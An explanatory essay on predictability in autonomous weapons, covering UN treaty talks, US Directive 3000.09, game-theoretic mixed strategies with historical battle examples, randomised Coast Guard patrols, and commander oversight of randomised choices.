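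Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, but the General Assembly doesn't need consensus.

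The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty prohibiting "unpredictable autonomous weapons", as Anews puts it. Its 2021 position described these as systems whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The description applies to how a force uses a weapon as well as to the weapon's design.

Opponents of a treaty have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. It already applies to autonomous weapons and prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. That is a good answer to the claim that these weapons have no rules. But existing law lets each state decide how much foresight is enough, and states may discover only after an attack that they disagree. A binding rule could set common limits in advance, though states could still argue over the word "sufficiently".

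Either approach would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count launchers, but predictability also depends on where and for how long a weapon operates. The same drone may be predictable during ten minutes over open sea and unpredictable during a day over a city. A useful rule would therefore have to cover how forces use the weapon, and outsiders would need its mission records to check compliance.

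### The US directive

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. One of its stated purposes is to "minimize the probability and consequences of" failures. Its testing requirements come closest to a standard of predictability. Developers must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

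These requirements address operational predictability because they cover the enemy and the conditions of use. But the directive sets no general numerical limit on how often a weapon may behave unexpectedly. A single limit would make little sense for both a missile interceptor over the ocean and a drone in a town, so reviewers have to judge each weapon separately.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and required annual reviews afterwards. That deadline fell in September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. As of December 2026, the 2023 edition therefore remains the best available guide to American policy.

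Congress is also considering whether to put the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill under which the Pentagon's testing office would ensure that weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The bill would require that operators be able to intervene and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful for estimating how often a system surprises its users, because serious accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate.

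The same office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which could leave fewer people to do more testing. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the full Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November, and congressional staff were negotiating a compromise with the House version. If Congress doesn't enact a final bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the proposal will expire.

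## Why behaviour should be hard for an adversary to predict

Infantry landing on a river bank need to know when a drone will stop firing there, but an enemy who also knew could wait until then to counter-attack. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, can help a force work out when hiding its plans is worthwhile. Haywood, an American colonel, applied it to two decisions from the Second World War in *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954), having already written on the subject in the Air University Quarterly Review (1950).

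Under US doctrine at the time, a commander chose the course of action with the greatest promise of success in view of what the enemy was capable of doing. The commander wasn't supposed to rely on a guess about what the enemy intended. Haywood saw a close analogy with a rule that game theorists call maximin. For each plan *a*, staff find the enemy response *b* that gives the lowest payoff *u*, then select the plan whose lowest payoff is highest:

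max over a of [ min over b of u(a, b) ]

### A convoy in the Bismarck Sea

In early 1943 a Japanese convoy was about to carry troops from Rabaul to Lae in New Guinea. Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, writes that radio intercepts had told the Americans where the convoy would start, where it was going and when. They didn't know whether it would pass north or south of the island of New Britain, and General George Kenney had to decide where to concentrate his search aircraft. Haywood compared the outcomes by the number of days Kenney's aircraft could expect to bomb the convoy:

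| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Search north | 2 | 2 |
| Search south | 1 | 3 |

Kenney could be sure of at least two days of bombing if he searched north but only one if he searched south, so he chose north, which had the better worst case. The Japanese wanted as few days of bombing as possible. They would face at most two days on the northern route but might face three on the southern, so they chose north too.

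Neither side would have gained by knowing the other's plan. Kenney would still have searched north if he had known that the convoy would sail north, and the Japanese would have faced two days of bombing on either route even if they had known where he would search. Game theorists call such an outcome a saddle point. Where one exists, a fixed choice is optimal, and a force can announce it in advance without doing worse.

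Haywood considered the doctrine conservative and thought game theory could show commanders the risk of departing from it. If Kenney believed the convoy would sail south with probability q, searching south would give him an average of 1 + 2q days, which is more than two days only if q is above one half.

The number of days of bombing is a crude measure of success, though. Allied crews claimed hits with 35 per cent of the bombs they dropped at low level but only 7.5 per cent of those they dropped from medium altitude, so the value of a day's bombing depended heavily on how they attacked. The crews sank all eight transports and four of the eight destroyers.

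### The gap at Avranches

Haywood's other case has no saddle point. In August 1944 American forces were pouring through a narrow gap at Avranches in Normandy. The German commander, Günther von Kluge, could attack westwards to close the gap or withdraw to the east. General Omar Bradley had a reserve that he could use to defend the gap, send east to harass a withdrawal, or hold back for a day. One plausible ranking of the six outcomes, from 1 (worst for the Americans) to 6 (best), is:

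| Bradley's reserve | Kluge attacks | Kluge withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the gap | 3 | 2 |
| Send east | 1 | 5 |
| Hold for a day | 6 | 4 |

Holding the reserve has the best worst case, 4. But if Kluge expects Bradley to hold it, he will withdraw, and Bradley would then do better to send the reserve east. If Kluge expects that, he will attack, and Bradley would do better to hold. Whatever either man chooses, the other can exploit it if he finds out.

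Bradley could escape this circle by choosing at random. If the ranks measure value, holding the reserve with probability two-thirds and sending it east with probability one-third gives him an average of 4.33 whatever Kluge does, slightly better than the 4 he could guarantee with a fixed choice. But if the reserve went east and Kluge attacked, the Americans could lose the gap, so a general who will fight this battle only once might reasonably refuse the gamble.

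In fact, Bradley held the reserve, and Hitler ordered Kluge to attack. Weidner, writing for the Warfare History Network, recounts British intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham's claim that the Allies had intercepted this order. Allied code-breaking was still secret when Haywood wrote, and *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* (1990) observes that facts revealed long afterwards bear on the core of his paper. If Bradley had known Kluge's choice in time, he could have secured a 5 or a 6 without randomising. Winterbotham's memoir is weak evidence of how early Bradley knew, but the gap between 4.33 and 5 or 6 shows why intelligence and secrecy matter when there is no saddle point.

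### Tannenberg and the trouble with ranks

In *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (2003), US Army lieutenant colonel Cantwell tried to turn Haywood's idea into a staff procedure. He used the 1914 German campaign against Russia at Tannenberg as an example, pairing four German courses of action with six Russian ones and ranking the 24 combinations by their benefit to the Germans.

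The German plan with the best worst case was to defend along the river Vistula, which guaranteed them a payoff of at least 9. The game had no saddle point, and a computer program calculated that the Germans should defend with a probability of 92.3 per cent and attack in the north with a probability of 7.7 per cent, for an average payoff of 9.46. Cantwell concludes that both sides would have gained from secrecy and deception.

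That conclusion is fairly robust because it depends only on the order of the outcomes. The percentages also depend on the spacing between outcomes, which ranks don't measure. If every outcome ranked 15 or above were worth twice its rank, the order would be the same, but the Germans should attack in the north only 3.6 per cent of the time.

The ranking also looks doubtful. The Germans attacked in the south and destroyed a Russian army. Cantwell ranks that plan below defending on the Vistula against every Russian course of action, so a program using his ranks would discard it at the start. One victory doesn't prove that the plan was sound, and Cantwell notes that some historians attribute the German success to Russia's failure to press its advantage in the north.

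Cantwell's method also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. He points out that after the 1991 Gulf War the allies claimed success, while Iraq's government counted its survival as a victory. He thinks the assumption is safer for tactics than for strategy.

### Guarding two gates

A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, so that an opponent can't know it in advance. Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theory in Defence Applications*, contrast it with a pure strategy, which completely specifies how a player will act. If each player has a finite number of pure strategies, the game always has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

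Suppose a camp has two gates and one guard team. The defenders lose 4 if the enemy attacks gate A while it is unguarded, 1 if the enemy attacks gate B while it is unguarded, and nothing if the attacked gate is guarded. If the team always guards A, an enemy who notices will attack B and the defenders will lose 1, whereas if it always guards B, they will lose 4.

Now suppose that the team guards A with probability p and B otherwise. The average losses are:

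- Attack on A: 4 × (1 − p)
- Attack on B: 1 × p

An enemy who knows p will attack the gate where the average loss is greater. The defenders do best by making the two losses equal, so 4(1 − p) = p and p = 0.8. The average loss is then 0.8 at either gate. Knowing the 80 per cent figure doesn't help the enemy, because only the choice for a particular night is secret.

Guarding A too often is safer than guarding it too rarely. Guarding it 90 per cent of the time gives an average loss of 0.9, compared with 1.2 at 70 per cent. Tossing a coin to decide which target to guard would be worse than always guarding A, because the enemy would attack A and cause an average loss of 2.

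An enemy can learn a regular rota, so it doesn't protect as well as a random draw. If the team guards A for four nights and B on the fifth, it still guards A 80 per cent of the time, but an enemy who works out the pattern can attack B on the first four nights and A on the fifth. The average loss is then 1.6 a night, twice the loss under random guarding.

Haywood found mixed strategies more difficult to apply but thought they might be useful, particularly for small military organisations. One likely reason is that a patrol leader makes similar choices every night. The good and bad results of choosing at random even out over many patrols, and an enemy has time to learn any pattern.

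A side doesn't always need to hide its plan. Denzel (2020), in *On Intelligence Part I*, describes a game in which two sides divide equal forces among three fronts, and the side that wins more fronts wins the game. Each side must put at least one unit on every front. With six units each, a side that sends two to every front can't lose, even if the enemy knows its plan. With nine units each, any fixed plan loses to an enemy who knows it. The enemy can copy the plan but move two units away from the strongest front, one to each of the others. Against three units on every front, for example, the enemy would send four, four and one.

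### Adding randomness to a policy

To find the best mix for the two gates, the defenders have to know what the enemy stands to gain from each attack. Often they don't. Paruchuri and colleagues (2006), in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, developed methods for making a patrol hard to predict without a model of the enemy. They measure unpredictability by entropy. For a single choice between options with probabilities pᵢ, it is:

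H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits if the choice is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. A policy makes many choices in sequence, so the researchers weight the entropy of each by how often the agent reaches that situation. Their program then solves:

maximise H(π) subject to E[reward | π] ≥ R

Here π is the policy and R is the lowest average reward the designers will accept. Suppose a patrol drone has one route worth 10 points and another worth 6, and R is 9. Always taking the better route earns 10 points but has no entropy. Choosing by coin toss has 1 bit of entropy but averages only 8 points. Under the program's solution, the drone takes the better route 75 per cent of the time, which averages 9 points and has 0.81 bits of entropy.

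This method is useful when a force knows little about its enemy, but higher entropy doesn't always make the force safer. At the two gates, the coin toss has the highest possible entropy and more than double the loss of the 80/20 mix. Defenders who know what each gate is worth should use that knowledge.

The floor also applies only to the average. Suppose one route is worth 10 points and a disastrous one is worth −90. A policy that takes the disastrous route 1 per cent of the time still averages 9 points, so it meets the floor, even though a commander would want that route removed altogether.

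### Coast Guard patrols

The US Coast Guard began using a system called PROTECT to randomise its boat patrols in Boston in 2011, and later extended it to New York (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012). The system treats security as a game in which the Coast Guard commits to a mixed strategy and an attacker watches the patrols before choosing a target. It then draws a schedule at random from that strategy, which sets out when crews leave, which areas they visit and what they do in each.

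PROTECT doesn't assume a perfectly rational attacker. It uses a model called quantal response, in which an attacker usually picks better targets but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of an attack on target j is:

qⱼ = exp(λUⱼ) / Σ exp(λUₖ)

Uⱼ is the attacker's expected gain from target j, and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best target. When λ is 0, the attacker chooses completely at random.

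At the two gates, if λ is 1.5 and the attacker gains what the defenders lose, guarding A 90 per cent of the time gives an average loss of 0.74, compared with 0.8 under the earlier mix. Against an attacker who makes no mistakes, the same schedule gives an average loss of 0.9, so designers who plan for an attacker's mistakes give up some protection against a better enemy.

Before PROTECT, the number of patrols in Boston followed a noticeable pattern by day, which largely disappeared afterwards. A Coast Guard team that assesses security from an attacker's point of view found that deterrence had improved. People who worked in the port also reported seeing the Coast Guard more often, although it hadn't added any boats.

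This is good evidence that a large organisation can use mixed strategies routinely, but much weaker evidence that they prevent attacks. Attacks on ports are too rare for their number to show an effect, the team belonged to the organisation it was assessing, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in the port caused the difference. Patrol boats in peacetime also face fewer coordination problems than units in a battle.

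### Deception and learned feints

A commander can hide a choice by randomising it, or use deception to encourage the enemy to expect the wrong one. In the Bismarck Sea, Australian Beaufighters approached the convoy at low level so that they would look like torpedo bombers. The ships turned towards them to present a smaller target, which let the Beaufighters rake them with cannon and machine-gun fire. This turn was the standard defence against torpedoes, so the Allies could rely on it. An enemy could exploit an autonomous ship that always made the same turn, much as the scripted enemy in Basak and colleagues' simulation could be ambushed.

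Agents can learn to mislead opponents without a specific reward for it. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players build armies and try to capture each other's base. Players see only the squares they own and those next to them. The agent first learned to predict experts' moves from 16,320 games, then improved through self-play. It earned rewards for winning and for gaining an advantage in land, army size and castles.

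Straka and Schmid describe feints and sidesteps that emerged as their agent trained. When two armies approached each other, the agent sometimes made unexpected movements that could confuse an opponent, including some they hadn't seen from top players. The agent reached the top 25 on the leaderboard for one-on-one games. But the evidence for the feints is a selection of replays. They didn't measure how often the agent feinted or whether the feints changed what opponents did, so some may simply have been good dodges.

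Self-play alone doesn't make an agent hard to exploit. The agent trained only to imitate experts could beat mediocre players, but opponents could easily exploit its narrow style. Self-play without the extra rewards produced an overly aggressive agent, which lost 72 per cent of its games against a version trained with those rewards.

Straka and Schmid also found a drawback to randomness. When they trained agents against opponents that chose moves at random from their policies, the agents concentrated on punishing the resulting mistakes. The researchers therefore had the training opponents always play their highest-rated move. A random choice is useful only if the options are good enough that an enemy can't punish them.

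An agent that learns deception also needs legal limits. The law of war permits ruses such as feints and decoys but prohibits perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to kill. A reward for winning doesn't distinguish between them, so designers have to remove perfidious actions before training.

### Legible to friends, opaque to enemies

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if someone who knows the robot's goal can foresee its path, and legible if someone who sees the start of the path can quickly work out the goal. A drone that immediately swings wide to the north makes its destination legible to friendly infantry, but also to an enemy observer.

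A force can avoid this by sending its infantry the chosen route over encrypted radio, so they don't have to infer it from watching the drone. If it expects jamming, it can instead load the same secret key into the drone and the infantry's tablets before the mission, and each device can use the key to calculate the same random choice. The infantry then know the route, but the drone's routes still look random to the enemy.

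Deterrence still depends on a rival foreseeing some of a force's behaviour. Schelling (1980) has chapters on randomising promises and threats and on threats that leave something to chance. Such a threat works only if the rival understands that the risk is real, even if neither side knows what will happen.

### Choosing at random among approved options

A force could try to satisfy both demands by limiting what it leaves to chance:

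1. Remove every option that breaks the law, the rules of engagement or the commander's orders.
2. Keep only the options that score close to the best of those remaining.
3. Have the commander approve this list and the probability of each option.
4. Draw one option as late as possible and tell the friendly units that need to know.

Suppose staff score five ways to cross the river, with these invented results, and keep any permitted option within 0.05 of the best:

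| Crossing | Permitted? | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the village | No | 0.76 | No |
| North ford | Yes | 0.73 | Yes |
| South ford | Yes | 0.71 | Yes |
| Boats at the bend | Yes | 0.69 | Yes |
| Rush over the bridge | Yes | 0.55 | No |

Choosing equally among the three listed crossings gives an average score of 0.71, which is 0.02 lower than always using the north ford. Suppose the enemy has one reserve company, and meeting it lowers any crossing's score by 0.3. If the force always uses the north ford and the enemy knows this, the score falls to 0.43. If the force chooses at random, it meets the company only one time in three, and the average score is 0.61. The commander doesn't know which crossing the program will draw, but has already judged all three acceptable and can foresee where the force might go and what could go wrong there.

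However, requiring every option to be good enough can rule out one that a mixed strategy needs. At the two gates, guarding B risks a loss of 4. A commander who refuses any option that could lose more than 2 would have to guard A every night and accept a loss of 1 instead of 0.8. The commander might well prefer this to leaving A open, but should know how much the rule adds to the loss. The increase could be much larger if the options differed more.

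### If the enemy captures the software

The 80/20 guard schedule still works if the enemy learns the probabilities, since the defenders chose them on that assumption. It fails if the enemy obtains the key that determines each night's choice. Cryptographers similarly aim for systems that remain secure when an opponent knows everything except the key. A force can change a key every day, but replacing a captured policy may take months.

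A leaked neural network is a harder problem because the enemy can run it millions of times to find inputs that make it misjudge an option. At the river, the enemy might place decoy guns near the south ford and the bend. If the program then gives both crossings low scores, only the north ford stays on the list and the program can no longer choose at random. The program could warn the commander whenever the list shrinks to one option, but the warning wouldn't show whether the guns were real.

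The enemy may also see preparations. If boats arrive at the bend six hours before dawn, a secret draw at midnight does little good. The force would have to prepare all three crossings, or appear to, and the extra work might outweigh the benefit of surprise.

### Coordination with friendly units

Units that randomise separately can surprise each other. If two companies each pick one of the three crossings independently and at random, there is a one-in-three chance that they pick the same one. A single draw for the whole force prevents this. It could assign one company to the north ford and the other to the bend, or the reverse, and every unit would receive the full assignment.

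Each additional option gives the enemy more to cover, but friendly units have to prepare for it too. Artillery crews would need three fire plans for three crossings, and medics would need three evacuation routes. A force might therefore do better with two rehearsed options than with six unrehearsed ones.

A late draw gives the enemy less time to learn the result, but it also leaves less time to tell friendly units. If the slowest unit needs 20 minutes to receive and act on the result, the draw has to take place at least 20 minutes before the operation. A unit that misses the message, or an ally without the secret key, needs a safe default, such as staying clear of all three crossings.

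### Responsibility for a choice made by lot

Suppose the program randomly selects the south ford and 12 soldiers die in an ambush there. Their families might object that the soldiers were sent there at random. The commander's best answer is that each crossing was reasonable given the information available, and that always using the north ford would have exposed more soldiers to danger. The commander decided to use a random draw and approved its options, and is responsible for both decisions.

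Choosing at random is harder to justify when the options differ in their danger to civilians. Under the First Additional Protocol, an attacker who can choose between military objectives that offer a similar advantage must select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A program therefore can't choose randomly between two such targets just because their weighted scores are close.

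Unpredictability may be a military advantage in itself for some choices of route or timing, but a force could use that argument to excuse almost any harmful option. A safer rule would be to randomise among patrol times, search patterns and approach routes whose risks to civilians are about equal, and not to randomise the choice of target.

Commanders also have to accept the result of the draw. If an officer at the two gates overrules half of the draws that send the guard to B, the team guards A 90 per cent of the time, and the loss against an informed enemy rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If the officer overrules them all, the loss returns to 1. Officers should still be able to stop an option when new information makes it unsafe, such as a family arriving at the ford. A record of the draw, the approved list and the reason for any override would help investigators distinguish a safety override from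 a commander redrawing until a favourite plan came up.
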